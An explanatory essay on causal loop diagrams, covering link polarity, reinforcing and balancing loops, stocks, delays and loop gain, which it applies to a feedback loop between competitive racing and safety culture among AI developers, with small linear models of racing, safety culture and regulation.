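# Feedback loops and causal direction in causal loop diagrams of risk

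## What causal loop diagrams are and what their arrows mean

A causal loop diagram is a map of cause and effect. Each arrow runs from one variable to another that the map's author believes it affects, and carries a plus or a minus sign. Closed loops are also marked on the map. In these, a change in one variable passes through others and returns to the first. The diagrams belong to system dynamics, the study of how feedback, accumulation and delay produce a system's behaviour over time. People draw them when effects seem to feed back into their causes. For instance, higher prices push up wages and higher wages push up prices, or competitive racing between developers weakens their safety culture and a weak safety culture makes racing easier.

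Causal loop diagrams use few symbols, and the only real difficulty is the exact meaning of the plus and minus signs, which system dynamicists have argued about for decades.

### Variables, arrows and signs

A variable is a quantity that can rise and fall, whether or not anyone has measured it. The Systems Thinker's *Guidelines for Drawing Causal Loop Diagrams* gives the rule of thumb that a variable should be a pattern, such as pump breakdowns throughout a plant, and not a single event, such as one broken pump. Its name should also not imply a direction of change. In *Thinking in Systems*, Donella Meadows writes "coffee intake" instead of "more coffee" because the same loop leads a tired person to drink more coffee and a jittery person to drink less.

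An arrow from A to B stands for a direct effect of A on B, and the sign on the arrow is its polarity. A plus sign means that a rise in A makes B higher than it would otherwise have been, and a fall in A makes B lower. A minus sign means that a rise in A makes B lower than it would otherwise have been, and a fall in A makes B higher. The sign describes only this arrow's effect, with every other influence on B held fixed.

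The sign on an arrow from A to B shows how a change in A makes B differ from what it would otherwise have been, not whether B rises or falls over time. For example, a town with 100 deaths and 60 births a year and no migration shrinks by 40 people a year. If births rise to 80, the town still shrinks, but by only 20 a year. The arrow from births to population has a plus sign because after a year the town has 20 more people than it would have had with 60 births.

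Beginners get this wrong. In *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, Schaffernicht describes showing his business students in Chile two graphs in which the cause steps up while the effect keeps falling, but stays above the path it would otherwise have taken. Most of them wrongly called the link negative. They strongly preferred a shorter definition, in which a plus sign means only that the two variables move in the same direction.

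Two short strokes across an arrow usually mark a delay between cause and effect. Only delays that are long compared with the rest of the diagram need the mark. The Systems Thinker gives the example of the link from long working hours to burnout, where someone can keep up sixty-hour weeks for a good while and then suddenly collapse.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A loop is reinforcing if it amplifies a change and balancing if it counteracts one. A loop with an even number of minus links, including zero, is reinforcing, and one with an odd number is balancing. This is because each minus link reverses the direction of a change and each plus link preserves it, so every pair of minus links cancels out. The sign of the loop is therefore the product of the signs of its links, with each plus link counted as +1 and each minus link as −1.

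Money in a savings account forms a simple reinforcing loop. A larger balance earns more interest (plus), and the interest adds to the balance (plus). There are no minus links, so an extra dollar leads to more dollars. In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows gives the example of $100 left in an account for twelve years. The balance grows to $126.82 at 2 percent annual interest and to $313.84 at 10 percent.

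A thermostat creates a balancing loop with one minus link. A warmer room means a smaller gap between the thermostat setting and the room temperature (minus), a larger gap brings more heat from the furnace (plus), and more heat warms the room (plus). If someone opens a window and the room cools, the gap widens, the furnace puts out more heat, and the temperature climbs back towards the setting. The setting is outside the loop, with a plus arrow into the gap. John Sterman, who directed the System Dynamics Group at MIT, recommends drawing such goals explicitly in The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, because seeing a goal in the diagram prompts people to ask who sets it and by what criteria.

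Loops with two minus links are less obvious. More soil erosion reduces plant growth (minus), more plant growth means more roots (plus), and more roots reduce erosion (minus). The two minus signs cancel, so the loop is reinforcing. Everything in this example is getting worse, but "reinforcing" and "plus" describe how changes spread, not whether they are good.

Sterman calls counting the minus signs the fast method, but he prefers to trace a small change in one variable around the loop and see whether the effect reinforces or opposes the original change. Both methods give the same answer when the signs are right, but someone who only counts can easily miss a mislabelled link. In *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, Richardson explains that beginners who think "when C drops, D rises" commonly mislabel the link with a plus because of the word "rises". To prevent this, he has them ask,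 for each arrow, what an *increase* at the tail does to the head.

### Stocks, flows and the quarrel over "same" and "opposite"

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like the water in a bathtub, and it changes only through its inflows and outflows. A flow is a rate, such as litres per minute. If the plug is in and the tap is turned down from ten litres a minute to five, the water keeps rising, but more slowly. Stocks are a large source of delay, since even a fully open drain takes time to empty a tub.

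By the 1990s many practitioners had replaced the plus and minus signs with the letters S and O, for a change in the "same" or the "opposite" direction. Richardson objected, using an epidemic as a counterexample. His diagram has three variables: the susceptibles, who can still catch the disease; the sick, who for simplicity never recover; and the infection rate, the number of people who fall ill each week. More susceptibles and more sick people both raise the infection rate, so the arrows from these two variables to the infection rate get an S. The arrow from the infection rate to the sick also gets an S, and the one to the susceptibles gets an O.

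Now take the late stage of the epidemic, when few susceptibles remain and the infection rate drops, say from 100 people a week to 50. If the letters were right, the number of susceptibles would go up and the number of sick would go down. Neither happens. Another 50 people leave the pool of susceptibles that week and another 50 join the sick. In symbols, with U for the susceptibles, K for the sick, r for the infection rate and c for a constant, Richardson's model is

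dU/dt = −r,  dK/dt = +r,  r = c · U · K.

Since r is never negative, U can never rise and K can never fall, whether r rises or falls. An inflow can only add to a stock and an outflow can only drain it, so a smaller inflow does not make the stock fall.

The problem extends beyond epidemics. Richardson argues that every loop in a complete system dynamics model contains at least one stock, so every such loop has at least one arrow for which S and O are wrong. Plus and minus signs avoid the problem because readers can take them to mean "adds to" and "subtracts from" wherever a flow meets a stock. The counterfactual definition also avoids it, because with 50 infections instead of 100, the town ends the week with 50 more susceptibles than it would otherwise have had. Richardson accepts this but thinks careful wording hides what the reader most needs to know, which is that one variable is a stock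 and the other fills or drains it. One of his preferred remedies is to keep the plus and minus signs and draw boxes around the obvious stocks.

The looser definition is still used despite his objection. Scheidegger, Bernhardsgrütter and colleagues (2023), in *Financial toxicity among cancer survivors*, define a plus link as one where the effect changes in the same direction as the cause. Yet they use the more careful counterfactual definition to explain the arrow from a patient's economic resources to employment, writing that with fewer resources employment is "higher than it would be otherwise". Schaffernicht is much harsher than Richardson, concluding that the diagrams cause so many misunderstandings that only experienced modellers should use them and teachers should drop them altogether. That seems too strong, at least for the signs. A reader who remembers the counterfactual definition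 and knows which variables are stocks will not make the epidemic mistake.

### When an arrow could be plus or minus

People drawing a diagram sometimes cannot agree on an arrow's sign because both signs seem right. Sterman's example in The Systems Thinker is the arrow from a product's price to the seller's revenue. Suppose a firm sells 100 units at $10, for revenue of $1,000, and then raises the price to $11. Revenue rises to $1,045 if sales fall to 95 units but drops to $935 if they fall to 85, so the sign seems to depend on how customers respond to the price.

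The remedy is to split the arrow, because price affects revenue in two ways. It sets how much the firm earns on each unit sold (plus), and it affects how many units people buy (usually minus), which in turn raises or lowers revenue (plus). Each of these arrows keeps its sign in both versions of the story. The algebra shows the same split. Revenue is R = p · q, price times quantity, and the effect of a small price change is

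dR/dp = q + p · (dq/dp).

The term q is the gain on the units the firm still sells. The other term is the loss from the units it no longer sells, and it is negative because dq/dp is negative. Plus and minus signs don't show which term is larger in magnitude. An arrow with an ambiguous sign therefore usually suggests that a variable is missing, in this case the number of units sold.

### Where the diagrams came from

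The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced path analysis, the ancestor of most causal diagrams, in 1918. The method did not allow feedback loops. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, works through Wright's 1920 study of guinea pig coat patterns, in which he estimated how much of the variation came from heredity and how much from environment. Wright drew arrows for the direct causes, based on what geneticists already knew about inheritance, and then used the correlations between related animals to estimate the strength of each arrow. In a randomly mating group, heredity accounted for 42.2 percent of the variation and irregularities of development for 57.5 percent, which left very little for the environment.

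System dynamics took the idea of feedback from engineering. In the mid-1950s, managers at General Electric asked Jay Forrester, an engineer who had just become a professor of management at MIT, about their appliance plants in Kentucky. Inventories there kept oscillating, and employment rose and fell in a three-year cycle that the business cycle did not adequately explain. Forrester simulated the plants by hand, including the company's rules for hiring and layoffs. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, he could show that the instability came from inside the firm. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, traces the idea from there through a 1956 memo and a 1958 article to *Industrial Dynamics*, the 1961 book that founded the field.

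In *The Second Cybernetics*, Maruyama (1963) complained that students of feedback had concentrated on self-correcting systems, such as thermostats, and neglected systems that amplify a small initial change, such as compound interest or a crack in a rock that widens as water collects in it and freezes.

Forrester drew his diagrams of stocks and flows for simulation. The simpler causal loop diagram came later. According to Schaffernicht, modellers first used it to explain simulation results to other people, and then to record people's beliefs at the start of a project. Some now use it without any simulation, and system dynamicists disagree about whether that is good practice. Scheidegger and colleagues used one without simulation to map how cancer drives some patients into financial trouble. They drew on published studies, interviews with five professionals, a series of workshops and interviews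 with eleven patients in Switzerland.

### An arrow is a hypothesis

Judging whether an arrow is correct requires a few terms from causal inference. A correlation is a tendency of two variables to move together or in opposite directions. A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables move together without either affecting the other. In an example from Sterman's article for The Systems Thinker, ice-cream sales and murders both rise in hot weather, so a diagram with an arrow from ice cream to murder would be wrong however strong the correlation. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts the arrows that normally point to it. If a city closed its ice-cream shops by decree, the weather would no longer affect sales, and the murder rate would not change.

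A directed acyclic graph is a causal diagram in which no path of arrows returns to its starting point. For example, a diagram can have arrows from lightning and from a dropped match to a forest fire, with no arrow leading back. Wright's guinea-pig diagram was a directed acyclic graph. A causal loop diagram is not, because by definition it contains closed loops.

Sterman requires every arrow to stand for a relationship its author believes to be causal, because a correlation reflects how a system has behaved so far and may break down when somebody changes a policy. But drawing the arrow does not test that belief. Wright, in *Statistical Methods in Biology*, called an arrow diagram a "qualitative interpretation" of a set of variables or, for anyone who preferred it, "a mere arbitrary point of view".

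Putting numbers on the arrows does not show that they point the right way, because the calculation assumes their directions. Columbia Public Health's *Path Analysis* cautions that a path model can fit the data well without validating the causal hypothesis in the drawing. Wright's calculation for guinea pigs assumed that heredity, environment and developmental irregularity all affect coat pattern and together account for all its variation. If h, e and d are the strengths of those arrows, then h² + e² + d² = 1. Dong points out that if one reverses the last arrow, so that coat pattern affects development, the equation becomes h² + e² = 1 and the estimates may change.

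That evidence has to come from outside the diagram. Scheidegger and colleagues kept an arrow only if the published literature supported it, at least one professional's cases required it, at least one patient's account included it, and no case or account contradicted it. This test is stricter than a workshop vote, but it still mostly shows that informed people agree about what causes what, and they can be wrong.

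## Drawing the two-way relation between racing and safety culture

People who write about competition and safety in AI usually make the one-way claim that racing erodes safety culture. Racing is how strongly competition pushes developers to build and release faster than their rivals. Safety culture is how much an organisation's people and routines prioritise safety over other goals. On a causal loop diagram, the claim is a single arrow from racing to safety culture, marked with a minus sign.

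*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts how Ford faced growing competition from imported cars in the 1960s and set out to design and build a new model in only 25 months. The car, the Ford Pinto, arrived ahead of schedule, with a petrol tank that could explode when another car hit it from behind. A single arrow from racing to safety culture is enough to represent this case, but it doesn't explain why the race itself would speed up.

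### Adding the return arrow

The return arrow runs from safety culture to racing. A developer with a weak safety culture has fewer people and rules to hold up a release, so it releases sooner and its rivals feel more pressure. With a stronger culture it would release later and its rivals would feel less. This arrow therefore also has a minus sign:

racing —(−)→ safety culture —(−)→ racing

Two minus links make a reinforcing loop. If a surprise launch raises the pressure a little, safety culture weakens and the pressure rises further. The loop can also be beneficial, since anything that strengthens safety culture eases the pressure, which strengthens safety culture further. The size of these further changes depends on the loop gain, which the signs don't show.

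Whether the loop between racing and safety culture is reinforcing or balancing depends on the signs of both effects. Many people would draw a double-headed arrow between the two variables, or a plain line labelled "related to", but neither shows these signs. The plain line is even vaguer than the double-headed arrow, which in path diagrams usually stands for an unexplained correlation that can exist even if neither variable affects the other.

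The sign of the return arrow is open to argument. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) notes that research teams may argue that they must get ahead of the competition and build powerful AI first because their motives are the purest. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that this would reduce risk, but a team that believes it will race harder the more it cares about safety. For that team, the return arrow is a plus and the loop is balancing. As with price and revenue, the remedy is to split the arrow. Caring about safety makes a team more willing to delay a release, which eases the race, but can also make it keener to be first, which intensifies the race. The rest of this example assumes that the willingness to delay matters more.

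The two directions probably have different delays too. A weak culture can bring forward the next release, because nobody asks for another month of tests. Racing is likely to take longer to weaken a culture, since careful people leave one at a time and skipping a test becomes a habit only after several repetitions. Safety culture therefore behaves like a stock, so if racing eases from intense to moderate, the culture may keep eroding, but more slowly.

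Each direction also needs its own evidence. Suppose several safety engineers resign after a rushed launch and blame the rush. Their accounts support the arrow from racing to safety culture, but they aren't evidence that the company's weaker culture then made its rivals hurry. The return arrow needs evidence that the company released earlier because a check was missing, and that its rivals changed their plans in response.

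### What happens along each arrow

"Racing erodes safety culture" leaves out how. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), competitive pressure often acts through other things, such as evaluation, safety margins and the timing of deployment, and analysts need to establish those effects in the particular setting they are assessing. Competition does not always reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Opening up the arrows gives a diagram with these paths:

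| Path | Signs, in order |
|---|---|
| racing → test time → safety culture | −, + |
| racing → budget and status of safety staff → safety culture | −, + |
| racing → personal cost of objecting → safety culture | +, − |
| safety culture → people and rules that can delay a release → release speed → racing | +, −, + |

Every path has exactly one minus link, so each agrees with the single arrow it replaces.

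The link from test time to safety culture is the easiest to get wrong. One shortened test does not make a culture weak, but if a company cuts testing every time to meet the launch date, staff learn that the date matters more, and new staff never learn anything else. The link could also run the other way, because a company that cares little about safety will schedule less testing. Someone drawing the diagram has to decide which effect they mean, or draw both. Otherwise they may count a short test both as a cause of weak culture and as evidence of it.

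Hendrycks and Mazeika define safety culture as the attitudes and beliefs of the people who build a system. They treat the safety team's resources, including its headcount and share of computing power, as a separate factor. This separation is useful here because a company can cut a safety team's computing power in an afternoon, while its employees' attitudes take much longer to change.

Objections matter in both directions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) says that safety culture makes safety actions legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one, and warns against treating culture as a mechanism that performs those actions. If so, culture slows a release only when someone objects or enforces a rule, and the arrow from culture back to racing is hard to believe unless the diagram includes those steps. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adds that a poor culture can lead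 an organisation's leaders to underestimate risk systematically. Leaders who hear about fewer problems have less reason to delay a release, even if they would have delayed it had they known.

Safety culture is harder to measure than to draw in a diagram. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies and gave eight of them 10 percent or less on risk culture. Scores varied widely for speak-up culture, which is whether staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. These scores reflect written commitments, and a company can promise to protect whistleblowers and still mistreat them. The scores also suggest that "safety culture" may be several variables that don't always move together.

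### Inside one firm and between firms

So far "racing" has been a single variable, which blurs the question of who is pressing whom. For two firms, A and B, the loop is longer:

pressure on A —(−)→ A's safety culture —(−)→ A's release speed —(+)→ pressure on B —(−)→ B's safety culture —(−)→ B's release speed —(+)→ pressure on A

This loop has four minus links, so it is also reinforcing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a closely related loop. One company cuts safety testing to release sooner, which improves its expected market position and worsens everyone else's. The others then make the same cut, and every company ends up investing less in safety than it would like, in roughly the same relative position as before.

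Safety culture can deteriorate through a loop inside a single firm. A weak safety culture lets a team release quickly, managers come to expect that pace, and they tighten the next schedule, which weakens the culture further. The key variable in this loop is schedule pressure, which can arise with or without competition. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the space race had largely faded by January 1986, when the Challenger shuttle exploded, yet a habit of keeping up the pace of launches had taken priority over safety at NASA.

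A firm's own board could break the internal loop by refusing to base the next deadline on one fast release, but it could not break the loop between firms so easily. If A slows down alone, the pressure on B falls somewhat, but B may keep racing because of a third firm, and A will have lost ground.

Racing can also reinforce itself through a loop between firms that bypasses safety culture. Firm A releases faster because it has bought more chips and hired more engineers, firm B feels the pressure and does the same, and A responds in turn. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes this kind of dynamic, in which one actor's acceleration pushes its competitors to accelerate while safety margins narrow. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and the opponent's behaviour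 and the fear of falling behind helped drive the unsafe choices. In both accounts, racing can reinforce itself without an arrow from safety culture back to racing. Racing could then erode safety culture without being affected by it, and repairing safety culture would do little to slow the firms down.

### What could hold the loop in check

One of the two obvious candidates for a balancing loop runs through accidents. A weaker safety culture leads to more incidents, incidents lead to regulation, and regulation forces companies to take more care. The loop's only minus link runs from safety culture to incidents. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026), a simulation project, contains a similar loop in which harms from AI anger the public, and the anger leads to regulation that limits further advances. The paper stresses that each step weakens and delays the effect. *From Linear Risk to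 Emergent Harm* (2025) likewise warns that feedback from regulation is often delayed and indirect, which makes it hard to tell what caused what.

Racing can also weaken this loop. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, commented that race dynamics contribute directly to lobbying for deregulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the idea of sacrificing regulation to win a national race persists partly because it suits companies that want less oversight. More racing then leads to more lobbying, which reduces regulation, which in turn increases racing. This path has two minus links, so it is a second reinforcing loop, and it runs through regulation, the supposed remedy.

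Warnings could prompt action before an accident does, but they have a similar weakness. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two competing labs, each with private evidence of danger. Each lab may suspect that the other is exaggerating the risk to slow it down, and each sets its threshold for acting too high because it fears losing its place in the race. One could add this to the diagram as a variable for the credibility of warnings, with a minus arrow from racing.

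The other candidate link runs through customers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a hospital or a bank can use an AI system only as fast as it can defend the resulting decisions, so the lab that can show who checked its system will sell first. That happens only if buyers ask. Otherwise, the first lab to pay for good governance gets nothing in return. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Ford's president at the time of the Pinto was fond of saying "Safety doesn't sell." Grey and Segerie contrast AI with the drug industry, where patients and doctors strongly prefer medicines with a proven safety record, and regulators and courts punish companies that cut corners. They argue that AI customers struggle to judge safety and may care more about features.

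Even if customers punish unreliable products, the loop may not be balancing. Suppose a firm loses sales because of a careless release. If its managers conclude that they need to test more, safety culture recovers and the loop is balancing. If they conclude that they are falling behind and must ship the next version sooner, the lost sales add to the pressure and the loop is reinforcing. Customers behave the same way in both cases, so the diagram needs an arrow for each of the managers' responses.

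### Common causes

Racing and weak safety culture could also appear together because a third factor, such as financial pressure, causes both. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that many frontier AI developers are start-ups with enormous losses, whose managers probably feel pressure to survive as well as to win. A firm running out of cash may hurry its next release to impress investors and, separately, cut its safety team to save on salaries. An observer comparing firms would then find that the fastest had the weakest safety cultures, even if racing and safety culture had no effect on each other.

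Where investment belongs on the diagram depends on what drives it. If low interest rates make funding plentiful, investment is outside the loop, with arrows leading into the loop. If investors fund companies for releasing quickly, investment is partly an effect of racing and belongs in a loop of its own.

A belief that powerful AI is near may be another common cause of racing and weak safety culture. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if nations believe artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give its owner a decisive advantage, they would even have an incentive to go to war to keep rivals from getting it. Such a strong belief would plainly intensify a race, but its effect on safety culture is less clear. Some developers might decide that they have no time for slow reviews, while others might become more careful because their system seems more dangerous. *Enabling Frontier Lab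 Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the worry in OpenAI's Charter that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". On that view, being close to AGI contributes to both the race and the lack of care.

Safety culture also has causes unrelated to racing. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people. The leak followed a procedural failure and poor maintenance, and the laboratory was under little competitive pressure. The diagram can keep its arrow from racing to safety culture, but such cases are a reason to add arrows from other causes.

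### How writers on AI risk describe the relation

Hendrycks and Mazeika name most of the variables for the diagram but few of the arrows between them. They list "systemic factors" that affect safety indirectly, including safety culture, the safety team's resources, incentives, competition pressures and regulation. They think competition can lead teams to cut corners and ignore troubling signs. They also criticise accident analysis that looks for a single root cause, because modern systems contain feedback loops and circular causation, but they don't describe a loop between competition and safety culture.

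In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) propose a "structural perspective" on risk. They look at how AI changes the environment and incentives in which people make decisions, and how that environment in turn affects decisions about AI. This two-way relation is between AI and its surroundings rather than between racing and safety culture. Their main example of the effect on safety is an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Career and market pressure reduced safety, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't suggest that Uber's lax safety then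 intensified the competition.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, comes closer to drawing the two-way relation. He divides structural risks into those that begin with social structures, those that begin with AI systems, and "deleterious feedback loops", though he admits that the division is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. His main example of a harmful loop is the AI race. Companies speed up deployment and may cut corners on safety, while governments invest more for national security, which reinforces the commercial race. This loop runs between companies and states, and the cut corners are a side effect. He also draws a causal loop diagram with two reinforcing loops, one about the information ecosystem and the other about power asymmetry, but neither includes safety culture. He says elsewhere that a company bypassing safety standards under market pressure "may trigger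 reinforcing dynamics", which suggests an arrow from safety culture back to racing, but he doesn't give a mechanism.

Hendrycks and colleagues do describe the return arrow. In one scenario, a corporate race leads a company to spend less on information security, and someone leaks its AI system. In another, an intense race and low organisational safety together lead a research team to mistake advances in general capabilities for advances in safety. That mistake speeds up development, which adds to competitive pressure and leaves less effort for controlling the models. This mechanism differs from the one in the table above because the team still believes it is working on safety, and nobody has removed a rule or silenced an objector. Both scenarios are imagined, and neither includes a real case in which one company's weak safety culture made its rivals go faster.

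## What a feedback loop does over time and what its signs leave open

A reinforcing loop runs away only if it is strong enough to overcome any tendency of its variables to fade, and plus and minus signs don't show how strong it is. Most variables in a diagram of risk fade when nothing renews them. For example, the pressure from a rival's launch wears off, and a company's habits drift back towards whatever its hiring, training and outside rules support. Even so, people often take "reinforcing" to mean "runaway". *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (2023) describes positive feedback loops as pushing a system in one accelerating direction, which leads to exponential growth. That is right for a savings account, where nothing drains the balance.

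### Loop gain and the multiplier

A model with two equations is enough to show this. Let R be racing and S safety culture, each measured on some index:

dR/dt = r − aR − bS

dS/dt = s − cS − dR

All the coefficients are positive. The constant r stands for outside influences that raise racing, such as plentiful funding, and s for outside support for safety culture, such as legal duties. The coefficients a and c set how fast racing and safety culture, respectively, fade on their own. The other two coefficients represent the arrows of the running example, with b measuring how much each unit of safety culture restrains racing and d how much each unit of racing erodes safety culture. The terms −aR and −cS are small balancing loops in which a variable acts on itself, and causal loop diagrams usually omit them.

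The loop gain is the size of the change that returns to a variable after one trip round the loop, per unit of initial change. To find it, suppose racing rises by one unit and stays there. Safety culture now erodes faster by d, and it falls until cS has dropped by the same amount, which means that S falls by d/c. The weaker culture restrains racing less, by b · d/c, so R rises until aR has grown by that much. The rise that comes back to racing is therefore

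g = bd/(ac).

That rise goes round the loop again and returns as g², then g³, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), which is finite. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the same answer:

R = (r − bs/c) / (a(1 − g)).

A lasting increase of Δr in the outside pressure would raise racing by Δr/a without the loop, and by 1/(1 − g) times that amount with it.

With a = c = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the gain is 0.4 and the multiplier is 1.67. If r = 8 and s = 10, racing settles at 5 and safety culture at 6. If r then rises permanently to 9, racing settles at 6.67 and safety culture at 4.67. Most of the rise in racing beyond the direct increase of 1 comes from the first trip round the loop, which adds 0.4, while the second adds 0.16. If regulators set the release dates, b might halve to 0.25, which would lower the gain to 0.2 and the multiplier to 1.25.

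The multiplier also applies to improvements. At the original values, a lasting one-unit rise in s strengthens safety culture by 1.67 units instead of 1 and lowers racing by 0.83. Joffe, Gambhir and colleagues (2012), in *Causal diagrams in systems epidemiology*, make this point about poor households, where bad health and poverty cause each other. Preventing malaria can raise a family's income, which improves its health further, though people tend to dismiss such a loop as a vicious circle.

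When g is below 1, a temporary push, such as a single alarming launch, raises racing only for a while, unlike a lasting one. Both variables then return to where they were, though more slowly than they would without the loop. With a = c = 1, the slowest part of the disturbance fades at a rate of 1 − √g, which is 0.37 when g is 0.4, so recovery takes about 2.7 times as long.

Now let b = 1 and d = 1.2, so that g is 1.2. Each trip round the loop amplifies the change, so the sum keeps growing. The formula 1/(1 − g) gives −5 here, but it no longer applies because the system doesn't move towards its resting point. The gap between racing and safety culture grows at a rate that approaches √1.2 − 1, or about 9.5 percent per unit of time, so it doubles roughly every seven units. The first disturbance determines the direction of change. A small fall in racing would lead to progressively less racing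 and a stronger safety culture.

*The Concept of Force in Population Dynamics* (Hayward and Roach, 2022) gives the general test for two variables with linear effects. In the notation used here, the system settles only if ac is greater than bd, which is the same as g < 1. The paper also simulates a case just past this threshold, where the corresponding ratio is 0.13/0.12, or 1.08. One variable starts at 1 and the other at 0. The first falls more and more slowly for 5.8 units of time, then starts to rise. The second doesn't begin to accelerate until time 10.8. Anyone who watched only the first five units would have concluded that the system was settling.

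The same structure occurs in ecology when two competing species each reduce the other. TIEE, a teaching publication of the Ecological Society of America, cites Robert May's 1973 work to support the claim that mutual harm is positive feedback and leads to instability unless self-regulation or other interactions limit it. In the racing model, a and c represent self-regulation.

Epidemics have a similar threshold. An outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case on average, and fades out if each causes fewer. Joffe and colleagues describe how Ronald Ross, who had established that mosquitoes spread malaria, worked out that the parasite could persist only above a critical number of mosquitoes per person, which he put at 40. Just as malaria could be eliminated without killing every mosquito, a loop can be kept from running away by weakening an arrow rather than removing it. In the runaway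 case, cutting b from 1 to 0.8 lowers the gain to 0.96. The system would then settle, but with a multiplier of 25, small pushes would still cause large changes.

### Saturation and thresholds

No real variable grows forever. Effects flatten out at the extremes, which economists and ecologists call saturation. For example, a firm that has already dropped every check can't release any faster by caring even less about safety, and a firm with an excellent safety culture still releases something.

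Saturation can turn a runaway loop into a system with two stable states. Take the case with a gain of 1.2 and measure both variables as distances from the middle resting point. Suppose that safety culture can add or remove at most 3 units of racing, however strong or weak it gets. Racing then rests wherever R equals 1.2R, with the right-hand side capped at 3 and −3. There are three such points:

- At R = 0, the slightest disturbance grows.
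- At R = 3, racing is intense and safety culture sits 3.6 units below the middle. Small disturbances fade, because the effect of culture has hit its cap.
- At R = −3, racing is mild and safety culture sits 3.6 units above the middle. Small disturbances fade here too.

If racing starts in the mild state, a lasting outside push of 0.4 moves it from −3 to −2.6, where it stays. A push of 0.6 raises it past −2.5, where the cap stops holding, and racing climbs to 3.6. If the push then disappears, racing falls only to 3. Returning to the mild state would take a lasting push of more than 0.5 in the other direction. A policy that would have prevented the jump might therefore be too weak to reverse it.

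Hayward and Roach describe a well-known natural example, the spruce budworm, an insect that eats the leaves of fir trees. Birds eat the budworms, but when budworms are scarce the birds look for food elsewhere, and when budworms are plentiful the birds can eat only so many. In scaled units, the budworm density x follows

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/M) − x²/(1 + x²),

where r is now the budworms' growth rate and M is the density the forest can support. With r = 0.5 and M = 10, the equation has stable states at about 0.68 and 7.32 and a threshold at 2. A forest with a density of 1.9 drifts back to a low level, and one with a density of 2.1 goes on to an outbreak. Hayward and Roach conclude that pest controllers should act before the birds' restraining effect reaches its peak, because after that the birds help less and less.

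As the gain of a loop approaches 1, the system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. Researchers look for this "critical slowing down" as a warning that a threshold is near, but it doesn't always help in practice. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports one such failure, for the collapse of honey bee colonies. A useful warning looks even less likely for racing and safety culture, because nobody has a continuous record of either comparable to hive temperature.

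### What delay does to a balancing loop

A balancing loop can overshoot if its correction arrives late. Suppose a regulator wants to bring incidents down to a target, and they are 10 per year above it. If each year's rules remove exactly the excess in the current figures, the excess is gone in a year. If the regulator instead works from the previous year's figures, the excess runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, and so on without end. In the third year incidents are on target, but the regulator is still responding to the second year and tightens the rules again.

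A gentler response avoids these swings. If the regulator removes only a quarter of last year's excess each year, the figures run 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9 and approach the target smoothly. If it tries to remove 1.2 times that excess, the swings get bigger every cycle. The loop has the same signs in all these cases.

Stocks can cause the same trouble because they act as delays. Hayward and Roach show that two stocks joined in a linear loop can oscillate only if the loop is balancing. Racing and safety culture form a reinforcing loop, so with nothing else in the model they can't oscillate. They can only settle at steady values or keep moving away from them. Regular cycles in either one would suggest that the diagram is missing a delayed balancing loop.

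### Adding incidents and regulation

The model so far leaves out the balancing loop through incidents and regulation. Racing can feed that loop directly too, because faster releases put more untried systems into use and so cause more incidents. Let Q be the strength of regulation, with incidents left implicit to keep the algebra short:

dS/dt = s − cS − dR + kQ

dQ/dt = u + eR − fS − qQ

Here k is the effect of regulation on safety culture, e and f are the effects of racing and safety culture on regulation through incidents, q is how fast regulation fades, and u is any outside demand for regulation. The equation for racing stays the same.

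Racing now affects safety culture along two routes with opposite signs. It erodes culture directly (minus), and it causes incidents that bring in regulation that strengthens culture (plus). If racing rises by one unit and stays there, safety culture changes by

−(d − ke/q) / (c + kf/q).

This is negative if d is larger than ke/q and positive if d is smaller. The table shows the effect of a lasting one-unit push on racing in five cases. In all five, a, c and q are 1. In the two cases with regulation, k and f are both 0.5.

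| Case | Change that returns to racing per unit | Final change in racing | Final change in safety culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5, d = 0.8, no regulation | 0.4 | +1.67 | −1.33 |
| b = 0.25, d = 0.8, no regulation | 0.2 | +1.25 | −1.00 |
| b = 1, d = 1.2, no regulation | 1.2 | does not settle | does not settle |
| b = 0.5, d = 0.8, weak response to racing (e = 0.6) | 0.2 | +1.25 | −0.50 |
| b = 0.5, d = 0.8, strong response to racing (e = 2.1) | −0.1 | +0.91 | +0.18 |

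The last two cases have the same diagram, with the same sign on every arrow. In one, more racing ends in a weaker safety culture, and in the other it ends in a slightly stronger one. Lobbying against regulation would make e smaller and push the system towards the weaker safety culture.

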